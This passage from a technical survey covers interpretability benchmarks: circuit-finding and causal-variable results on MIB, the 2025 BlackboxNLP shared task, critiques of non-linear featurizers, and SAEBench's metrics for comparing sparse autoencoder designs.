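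The benchmark also includes uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask over all the edges at once to preserve the model's output while keeping few edges. Another method, information flow routes, uses no interventions and keeps an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input.

### Which methods find good circuits

The table covers the three pairings on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method. Its last column comes from a model with a known circuit.

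| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: MCQA, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: MCQA, Qwen | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
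| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best overall. Its lead is clear on CPR and slight on CMD. Across all eleven pairings, its average CPR is 1.56, compared with 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for plain EAP. The average CMDs are 0.07, 0.09 and 0.08, respectively. Better slope estimates explain much of the advantage over plain EAP. EAP-IG-activations fell behind mainly when Llama was tested on ARC questions, where its CMD was about twice that of the other two methods.

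A method can also get a high CPR from circuits that match the model poorly. On the IOI task with Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs scored 3.20, which means its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly, on average, as Gemma does.

Exact edge patching scored best on GPT-2's IOI task but poorly on Qwen, even though it measures each edge's effect instead of estimating it. One possible reason is that its long running time forced Mueller and colleagues to use fewer examples. Another possible, more fundamental reason is that patching tests edges one at a time, and the effect of removing many edges together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. If two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one, removing either one alone changes nothing. Both edges therefore score zero, and a circuit that leaves out both fails. Attribution methods share this weakness. Learned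 masks consider edges jointly, but they did not come first overall either.

Other differences partly reflect the benchmark's design. EAP found better circuits with counterfactual values than with average activations (a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29 on GPT-2), but the evaluation also ablates with counterfactual values. Methods that select whole nodes did badly on CMD because each node adds many edges, which quickly uses up the size limit.

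The CMD scores barely changed on the private test set. Most CPR scores were also similar, but on the ARC challenge set EAP-IG-inputs fell from 0.98 to 0.31, not far above the score for random circuits.

### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuits of Llama or GPT-2, so neither CPR nor CMD can show whether a method has found the right edges. To check this, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four attention heads each, to perform IOI using a circuit they specified in advance. They followed the approach of InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues' (2024) set of models with built-in circuits.

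The score here is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score 0.5. Unlike CMD, AUROC penalises a method for missing important edges even if the circuit's behaviour looks right without them.

The ranking differs from the others. EAP-IG-activations came first with 0.81, followed by EAP with average activations at 0.78. That version of EAP did much worse than ordinary EAP on most CMD tests. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, the same as information flow routes, whose CMD on real models is often close to random. Exact edge patching scored 0.28, worse than guessing.

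These results give reason to doubt that a circuit with a good CMD has the right edges, but they come from one small model with a simplified circuit. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so a gap of a few hundredths between methods may mean nothing. Researchers now study how often faithfulness scores misrank circuits.

### Testing for a carry

The causal variable track tests whether some features of an activation play the role of a variable in an algorithm. Its score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the variable's value for one input is replaced with its value for the other. In the addition example, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32 in both the network and the algorithm.

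Let $D$ be the set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$, $X$ the variable in the algorithm $H$, and $\Pi$ the features in the network $N$. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\right]$$

The subscripts mean that the variable or the features take the values they have on $c$. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Mueller and colleagues leave out inputs that the model gets wrong.

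The result depends heavily on how base and counterfactual inputs are paired. For example, the base 17 + 75 = 92 and the counterfactual 11 + 71 = 82 add numbers with the same tens digits, but only the base has a carry. Replacing the base's carry with the counterfactual's should therefore give 82. But replacing features that hold the tens digit of the answer would also give 82. Pairing the base 17 + 25 = 42 with the counterfactual 30 + 47 = 77 separates the two hypotheses, because replacing the carry gives 32 and replacing the answer's tens digit gives 72.

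Half of MIB's addition pairs don't distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer, and the other half are random. DAS seemed to find a carry in Llama's middle layers on the first half, but it failed completely on the random half. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features probably held the tens digit. DAS's best score for the carry, 65 percent, is therefore an average of an apparent success and a failure. An intervention with no effect would score about 25 percent.

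Llama may not use a carry, or may store it in a form that linear methods can't isolate. Gemma's scores were at chance. The two models' results probably differ because Gemma tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama tokenizes each number as a single token.

### Comparing features

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right option and then retrieves the letter there. In the salmon example, the base has pink at D, the fourth option. The counterfactual has the letters E, Z, F and L, with pink third. If an experimenter copies the position features from the counterfactual into the base, the model should answer C, the third letter in the base. Copying the features for the answer letter instead should make it answer F.

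Mueller and colleagues compared the same methods as in their version of RAVEL: DAS, and masks over neurons, principal components and SAE latents. The full-vector baseline copies the whole activation. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Method | Position, MCQA: Gemma | Position, MCQA: Llama | Position, ARC easy: Gemma | Position, ARC easy: Llama | Carry: Llama |
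|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons with mask | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| PCA with mask | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| SAE with mask | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best in every column. For position, SAE latents did worse than neurons and, at the best layer, worse even than the full vector. Across all tasks, Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons as features for known variables.

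Reconstruction error doesn't explain this result, because after the intervention the experimenters added back the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The SAEs also came from established public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. A weaker objection is that Mueller and colleagues didn't search thoroughly for the best training settings, and a mask over SAE latents has far more entries to learn than a mask over neurons. MCQA has only about 100 training questions and 50 in each test set, so small gaps there are unreliable. But ARC's easy set has more than 2,000 training questions, and SAEs still trailed neurons by 10 to 15 points at the best layer.

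The best-layer score is not very informative for the variable that holds the answer letter. Copying the whole activation at the last token of the last layer must transfer the answer, since the model is about to output it, so the full vector scores 99 or 100 percent at its best layer. Averages over layers are more informative. On MCQA in Gemma, they are 95 percent for DAS, 84 for neurons, 73 for SAE latents and 61 for the full vector.

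IOI has a different score because its variables change the answer by degrees. Earlier work had found four attention heads in GPT-2 that tell the model which name to avoid, using both the name itself and its position. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula for the difference between the logits of the two names:

$$0.048 + 0.768\,T + 2.005\,P$$

$T$ is 1 normally and −1 when an intervention swaps the name signal, and $P$ is defined the same way for the position signal. The score is the mean squared error between this prediction and the network's output. For the name variable, DAS got 2.08, masked neurons 2.35 and the full vector 2.82. DAS was again the best, but its typical error is about 1.4, and swapping the name signal moves the prediction by only 1.5, so even DAS separates name from position quite roughly.

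### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing language models used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams and two featurizers from one team.

The circuit entries mostly refined existing methods. One team averaged the edge scores of plain EAP, both EAP-IG versions and a learned mask. On the private IOI data for GPT-2, this achieved a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG-inputs alone and 2.39 for exact edge patching. Because some edges help on certain examples and hurt on others, another team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also balanced helpful edges against edges with large effects of either sign. This did well on most model-task pairings, but its CMD for Llama on MCQA was 0.45, compared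 with about 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method was among the best for GPT-2 on IOI but did poorly for Qwen on the same task.

Both featurizers extended DAS. The more flexible one passes the features $x$ through a small neural network during training:

$$h = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h)$$

$W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices. GeLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU, and tanh maps each value to between −1 and 1. The simpler version, which the organisers call orthogonal, keeps only the tanh step.

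Both versions made large gains over DAS on RAVEL. At the best layer of Llama, they scored 89 percent on continent, up from 83, 79 on language, up from 70, and 78 and 79 on country, up from 64. The extra flexibility of the full network made little difference on RAVEL, although it helped slightly on multiple-choice position. The carry score stayed at 65 with the simpler version.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. They base this warning on a theorem published earlier that year.

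### When a featurizer can find anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some featurizer aligns the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The featurizer must be invertible but can otherwise be as complicated as necessary.

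The carry shows roughly why this works. If every sum produces its own activation, a complex enough featurizer can identify the sum from its activation, compute the carry and write it into one coordinate. After an experimenter changes that coordinate, the inverse function can pick an activation that makes the network output the required answer. IIA is then 100 percent even if the network never computes a carry, because the featurizer computes it instead.

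The experiments suggest that training can find such featurizers in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as featurizers on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On IOI, these featurizers reached 100 percent accuracy even when the language models had random weights. An eight-layer featurizer kept nearly perfect accuracy throughout the largest model's training, even though that model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear featurizers followed the model's own performance much more closely.

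A second experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and decides whether the inputs are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear featurizers, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, a pattern that an earlier paper had interpreted as evidence about where the network stores its intermediate results. With non-linear featurizers, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The exception was the hypothesis that the network simply copies its first input, for which accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every featurizer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the featurizer being too small, but the result does show that a featurizer of practical size can't fit every hypothesis.

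Some variables may have a non-linear form, which a linear featurizer would miss. But allowing any non-linear function makes the test meaningless, and no principle determines how much flexibility to allow. Researchers who train probes had the same argument years earlier, over whether a powerful probe reveals what a model represents or just learns the task itself, and never settled it.

### Replies to the objection

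The most promising reply is to test whether a featurizer generalises. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists for a given set of inputs, but not that it works on new ones. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy on IOI was low when the training and test sets had no names in common. MIB's private IOI data also shares no names with the training set, so it should expose a featurizer that has memorised names, but no team entered a featurizer for IOI in the shared task.

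*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also gives generalisation and prediction a central role. It connects the theorem to an old problem in the philosophy of computation. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped onto the program's states in the right order, and critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. Philosophers responded by adding requirements for the mapping, and the same can be done here, for instance by allowing only linear featurizers.

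The shared task gives some further reason to worry less that featurizers can fit any hypothesis. Its featurizers use the extra functions only during training, and the simpler one failed to raise the carry score, which such a method should have been able to do. This evidence is weak because the team did not report results for the more flexible one on addition. Running the same featurizers on an untrained model would be a more direct check.

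Restricting the test to linear featurizers doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear method can join two unrelated directions. For example, one direction in a model might separate "man" from "woman", and another might control whether the next verb is "is" or "are". If a learned direction mixes the two, an interchange from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence can change the verb to the plural. The result looks like a variable that links gender to number, although no such link exists in English and the model doesn't use one.

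This resembles the two-number example from Makelov and colleagues, but in their example the direction that changed the output was inactive on ordinary inputs. Defenders of interchange interventions had answered that using inactive directions isn't necessarily a fault. A parasite feature instead uses a direction that the model normally uses for something else. The 2026 paper found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concludes that high intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature. Its featurizers were slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS, so the experiments do not directly show that MIB's own DAS scores are inflated.

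## SAEBench and its eight scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge a new SAE design by its trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. If two SAEs have the same number of active latents per token, they prefer the one that reconstructs activations more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether SAEs that do better on this trade-off also do better on other measures. They found that a design's rank on fidelity is a poor guide to its rank on tasks. They released a first version in December 2024 and the full benchmark in March 2025, with more than 200 SAEs that they had trained. SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, but it also includes principal components and a few other methods as reference points.

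### Seven designs

The designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low. The original ReLU SAE penalises the sum of the latent strengths, which also weakens latents that ought to be strongly active, a distortion called shrinkage. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the K strongest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the strongest $B \times K$ latents across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. In a Gated SAE, one calculation determines whether a latent is active and another determines how strong it is. P-anneal keeps a penalty but gradually changes it during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents.

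The seventh design, the Matryoshka SAE, also changes what the SAE has to reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the loss is, apart from a small auxiliary term,

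$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Their version for Gemma-2-2B has dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every activation without the rest, which pushes them toward general concepts and allows later latents to specialise.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target sparsities, with L0 from 20 to 640. The activations came from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, and every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The main results are for the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

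The table shows what each of the eight scores tests and how it relates to faithfulness and utility.

| Score | Question | What the test changes | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Can the reconstruction replace the activation? | The model's activations | Fidelity |
| Autointerpretability | Does a description predict when a latent is active? | Nothing | Neither |
| k-sparse probing | Do a few latents identify a concept? | Nothing | Utility (concept detection) |
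| Feature absorption | Does the latent for a general concept have gaps? | Nothing | Neither; it diagnoses a fault |
| RAVEL | Can one attribute change alone? | The model's activations | In between |
| Unlearning | Can latents remove a body of knowledge? | The model's activations | Utility |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can latents remove a bias from a classifier? | A classifier's input | Utility |
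| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Do the latents for one class affect only that class? | A classifier's input | In between |

### Reconstruction and descriptions

Loss recovered is the measure of reconstruction fidelity introduced earlier. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ as the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ as its loss with the SAE's output and $H_0$ as its loss with zeros,

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

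Replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros damages the model's predictions so badly that most SAEs score close to 1. Differences of a few hundredths can therefore matter.

For the autointerpretability score, GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 latents from each SAE and then uses each description to classify 14 new passages. Two of these are the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two come from its other activating passages, and ten are random. A judge who always answered that the latent was inactive would usually be right about ten of the 14, or 71 percent. The useful part of the scale therefore starts well above 50 percent. For comparison, a published Gemma Scope SAE scored 84 percent in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

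### Finding a concept in a few latents

Suppose the concept is being a nurse, and the texts are short biographies. In $k$-sparse probing, the experimenter averages each latent's strength over the tokens of each text and picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between nurses and everyone else. The experimenter then trains a logistic regression to recognise nurses from those $k$ numbers alone. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, covering professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics.

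The main results use $k = 1$, so a design does well only if it has a single latent close to the concept. All the SAEs clearly beat single entries of the raw activation, which reach 65 percent accuracy. An ordinary probe on the whole activation is much harder to beat. The *SAE Bench* software page now lists a second version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets.

Feature absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two latents, one for the word and one for the initial letter. The SAE uses fewer active latents if it includes the direction for S in the "short" latent and leaves the "starts with S" latent off. The "starts with S" latent then fires on most words that start with S but misses some for no obvious reason.

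*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates the effect on artificial data, with a parent feature active 40 percent of the time and a child feature active in 60 percent of those cases. With a separate latent for each feature, an average of 0.64 latents are active. If the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction, the average falls to 0.40 and the reconstruction is just as good. BatchTopK SAEs also do this, even though they have no sparsity penalty, because each latent left inactive allows another to be active.

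To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary probe for each first letter and treat its direction $p$ as the true one. The main latents for the letter are the best single latent and any others that clearly improve its detection. On each word that the probe gets right, the score compares how much the main latents and the absorbing latents contribute along $p$. With $a_i$ as a latent's strength and $d_i$ as its direction,

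$$\text{Absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 2 on the word "short" and the "short" latent contributes 6, absorption is 6/8, or 0.75. Absorption is zero if the main latents account for the whole component along $p$. The final score averages absorption over words, and lower is better.

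The original metric also required that ablating the absorbing latents affect the model's spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this requirement because, by the later layers, the model has already moved the information about the first letter to another token. Their version works at every layer, but it no longer checks that the model uses the direction.

### Changing the model through its latents

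SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. It uses a mask trained for both cause and isolation to select the latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, whereas the original used a linear classifier. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues combined DAS with a mask and got a disentangle score of 0.87. The Gemma Scope SAE that scored 84 percent on descriptions gets 0.71.

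SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back in most tests that edit latents, but not in RAVEL, because doing so often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. An SAE that reconstructs badly can therefore lose points on RAVEL even if its latents separate the attributes well, so this score partly depends on fidelity.

The unlearning test uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. It counts only questions that the model originally answers correctly in every order of the options, to exclude lucky guesses. The experimenter finds latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely active on Wikipedia, and sets each one to a negative value whenever it activates, which pushes the model away from the concept. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE. It keeps those that preserve at least 99 percent accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history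 and geography, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among them.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SCR automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person removes a classifier's bias by choosing SAE latents to ablate. Suppose someone trains a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier will use gender as well as profession, so it will make many mistakes on a balanced test set, which also has female professors and male nurses.

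The experimenter trains a second classifier to predict gender and uses it to find the latents that contribute most to that prediction. Setting the top 20 to zero in the SAE's output should remove the gender signal, so the biased classifier now has to rely on profession. With $A_{\text{base}}$ as its accuracy on the balanced set before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ as its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ as the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept,

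$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

With invented accuracies of 65, 80 and 95 percent respectively, the score is 15/30, or 0.5.

An SAE can fail this test in two ways. If it spreads gender over 200 latents, removing 20 leaves much of the bias in place. If it has latents for combinations, such as female nurses, removing them also destroys information about profession. SCR uses four pairs of professions, where the unwanted signal is gender, and four pairs of product categories, where it is review sentiment.

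TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. For each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, the experimenter trains a classifier and finds the latents most relevant to it. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablation of the latents for class $i$. The score is the average drop for the intended class minus the average drop for the others:

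$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If ablating the accountant latents costs the accountant classifier 25 points and the others 3 points on average, that class contributes 0.22. (The published formula has the differences the other way round, which would make good scores negative.)

Karvonen and colleagues introduced SCR and TPP because RAVEL and unlearning can succeed by changing a few influential latents, even if many others also represent the concept. Setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the experimenter has found every latent that represents it. But neither SCR nor TPP runs the language model after the ablation, since the classifier reads the SAE's output directly. A good score therefore shows that the latents separate the concepts, but doesn't show whether the model uses them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder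 Benchmarks Reliable?* later concluded that researchers should not use either score to evaluate SAEs.

### Fidelity and task scores across designs

At L0 below 100, the fidelity ranking from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, most of the designs were about equal, but p-anneal and ReLU were still behind.

Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth on fidelity, but at L0 between 40 and 200 they scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30 to 40 percent on SCR and absorption. In their online summary, Karvonen and colleagues more cautiously describe the sparse probing result as near the best. P-anneal SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered.

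Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs lose little fidelity. At an L0 of 40, theirs explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, while absorption was 0.05 compared with 0.49. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on SAEBench, so it isn't fully independent support. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar split on artificial data with known features, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best and another design had the best reconstruction.

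Fidelity did identify the worst design: ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered and also on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The five designs other than ReLU and Matryoshka often had similar task scores, which left few differences for fidelity to predict. The evidence that fidelity is a poor guide to task performance therefore comes largely from Matryoshka SAEs. Their advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the supervised scores to work well.

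One early result shows how a task score can mislead. In the December 2024 version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs, but after the researchers improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers now think the original ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never activated.

How fidelity relates to task scores also depends on what differs between the SAEs. Raising L0 improves loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP and reduces absorption, so fidelity and these scores improve together when sparsity varies. Descriptions are often better at low L0, while SCR and sparse probing tend to do best in the middle of the range. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new design at several sparsities, against baselines trained the same way. Otherwise a design might seem better only because more of its latents are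 active. They suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

### Why wider dictionaries do worse on some tasks

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and autointerpretability for every design. But absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most. Only Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on disentanglement as they got wider. Among the published Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents and cover a 9-billion-parameter model as well, wider ones also reconstruct better and have latents that are easier to describe, but do worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

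The proposed cause is feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation marks. A larger one can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each of which includes the general punctuation direction. Each token still needs only one latent, and the reconstruction is more precise. But no latent represents punctuation in general, so anyone who wants to remove the concept has to find all the separate latents. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about a third of the latents represented new concepts after the dictionary doubled in size. The others resembled concepts that the smaller SAE already had.

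The fixed number of ablated latents doesn't seem to be the main reason for the SCR result. Ablating 20 latents changes a smaller share of a large dictionary, so it might be expected to have less effect. But when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500, most designs still did worse at the larger width.

The Matryoshka results fit the splitting hypothesis well, because the design discourages splitting and does not get worse with width. Bussmann and colleagues also measured splitting directly and found that, at an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. ReLU SAEs fit the hypothesis less well, because they also improved with width when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents, although their SCR scores were the lowest of any design. Training time could matter too, since wider SAEs may need more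 data than narrow ones but were given no more.

### Training an SAE to preserve predictions

Another way to study the relationship is to vary how well the same design preserves the model's predictions and see whether the task scores change too. Ordinary SAE training minimises the error in the activations, but some errors affect the model's predictions much more than others. End-to-end training also penalises changes in those predictions. It takes a lot of compute because the language model has to run repeatedly during training.

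Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested a cheaper version that adds this penalty only for the last 25 million tokens of training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's predictions with the SAE's output differ from its normal ones. The weight $\alpha$ changes with each batch to keep the two terms equal. This short fine-tuning closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in prediction loss (cross-entropy) between the original activations and the SAE's output. At most sparsities, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time.

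The task scores did not improve consistently. Karvonen also fine-tuned existing SAEBench SAEs for 15 million tokens. In ReLU SAEs, sparse probing and RAVEL scores improved substantially, while SCR scores got worse. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller. SCR and TPP scores improved, while RAVEL and unlearning scores got worse.

SAEs trained fully end-to-end had about the same cross-entropy as the fine-tuned ones but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Two SAEs can therefore preserve a model's predictions equally well and still have quite different latents. Karvonen suggests that the lower scores may come from training on consecutive tokens, which are correlated, instead of shuffled ones. A larger batch size should reduce this problem, but it made little difference when he tried it for fine-tuning, and he did not test it for full end-to-end training.

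Karvonen also raises the possibility that end-to-end SAEs are more faithful to the model's internal computations, which may themselves be entangled. If so, a low disentanglement score would be a consequence of representing the model accurately. SAEBench can't settle this, because even RAVEL, which intervenes on the model, scores an SAE higher for having separate latents for separate attributes.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, got a more favourable result by leaving the SAE unchanged and fine-tuning the language model around it. This closed 30 to 55 percent of the cross-entropy gap in their tests on Gemma Scope SAEs. On SAEBench, it raised the average SCR score of their own TopK SAE from 0.289 to 0.314, average TPP from 0.111 to 0.145 and sparse probing from 0.732 to 0.760, while autointerpretability and absorption barely changed. Fidelity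 and task scores improved together here, but the gains are modest and come from one SAE. The method also changes the model that the SAE is supposed to explain.

### Whitening the activations

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and many of their entries are correlated. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, remove both properties before training. If $\mu$ is the average activation, the columns of $E$ are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each of them, the whitened activation is

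$$z = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu)$$

For example, if the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one component and 1 along another, whitening divides the first by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The SAE encodes and reconstructs $z$, and the reverse transformation turns its output back into an ordinary activation. Sarawatula and Klindt trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with and without whitening, using the same two models as SAEBench. The table gives averages over all widths and sparsities.

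| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

With whitening, ReLU SAEs got worse on both measures of fidelity but improved on all three task scores. TopK SAEs also got worse on fidelity and improved on sparse probing, but their changes in SCR and TPP were not statistically significant. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372 percent gain in TPP for ReLU SAEs, which is large mostly because the starting score was low. Even after whitening, ReLU SAEs scored lower on SCR and TPP than ordinary TopK SAEs.

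The sparse probing result is the most convincing because it appears in both designs and doesn't depend on SCR or TPP. A plausible explanation for the drop in fidelity is that whitening gives every direction equal importance, including some that may be mostly noise, so the SAE may use part of its capacity to represent noise.

### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one number, because someone who needs accurate reconstruction would weight them differently from someone who needs readable latents. The metrics also have different scales and different amounts of noise, so any set of weights would be arbitrary and could hide the trade-offs that the benchmark is meant to reveal. For example, whitening lowers a ReLU SAE's loss recovered score by 0.026 and raises its TPP score by 0.078. This is a net improvement if the two scores are weighted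 equally, but not if loss recovered is given four times the weight.

SAEBench also acknowledges several limits. The supervised metrics need labelled concepts, so they examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents, and the small number of concepts makes some scores noisy. Sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range and do little to separate the designs. The unlearning metric relies on a single test set because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the others to measure a loss of knowledge. Unlearning scores also depend on the layer. In the Gemma Scope results, they were close to zero at the deepest layer tested in each model, regardless of SAE width.

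No metric captures what a researcher might learn from examining latents by hand, and the results may not carry over to other models and layers. Karvonen and colleagues kept several tasks for variety even though other methods outperform SAEs on them. A high score can therefore show that one SAE is better than another without showing that an SAE is the right method for the task.

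## AxBench and the comparison of concept detection with steering

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares SAEs with much simpler methods, including prompting, whereas SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. AxBench scores methods on detecting a concept in a text and on steering a model to write about it. Prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning, and SAEs did poorly at both tasks. Because AxBench scores very different kinds of methods on both tasks, their detection and steering rankings can be compared directly, and the two agree only weakly.

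### Concepts and test texts

AxBench takes its concepts from machine-written labels for the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs, published on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Using these labels should favour the SAE, which has at least one latent that is supposed to match each concept.

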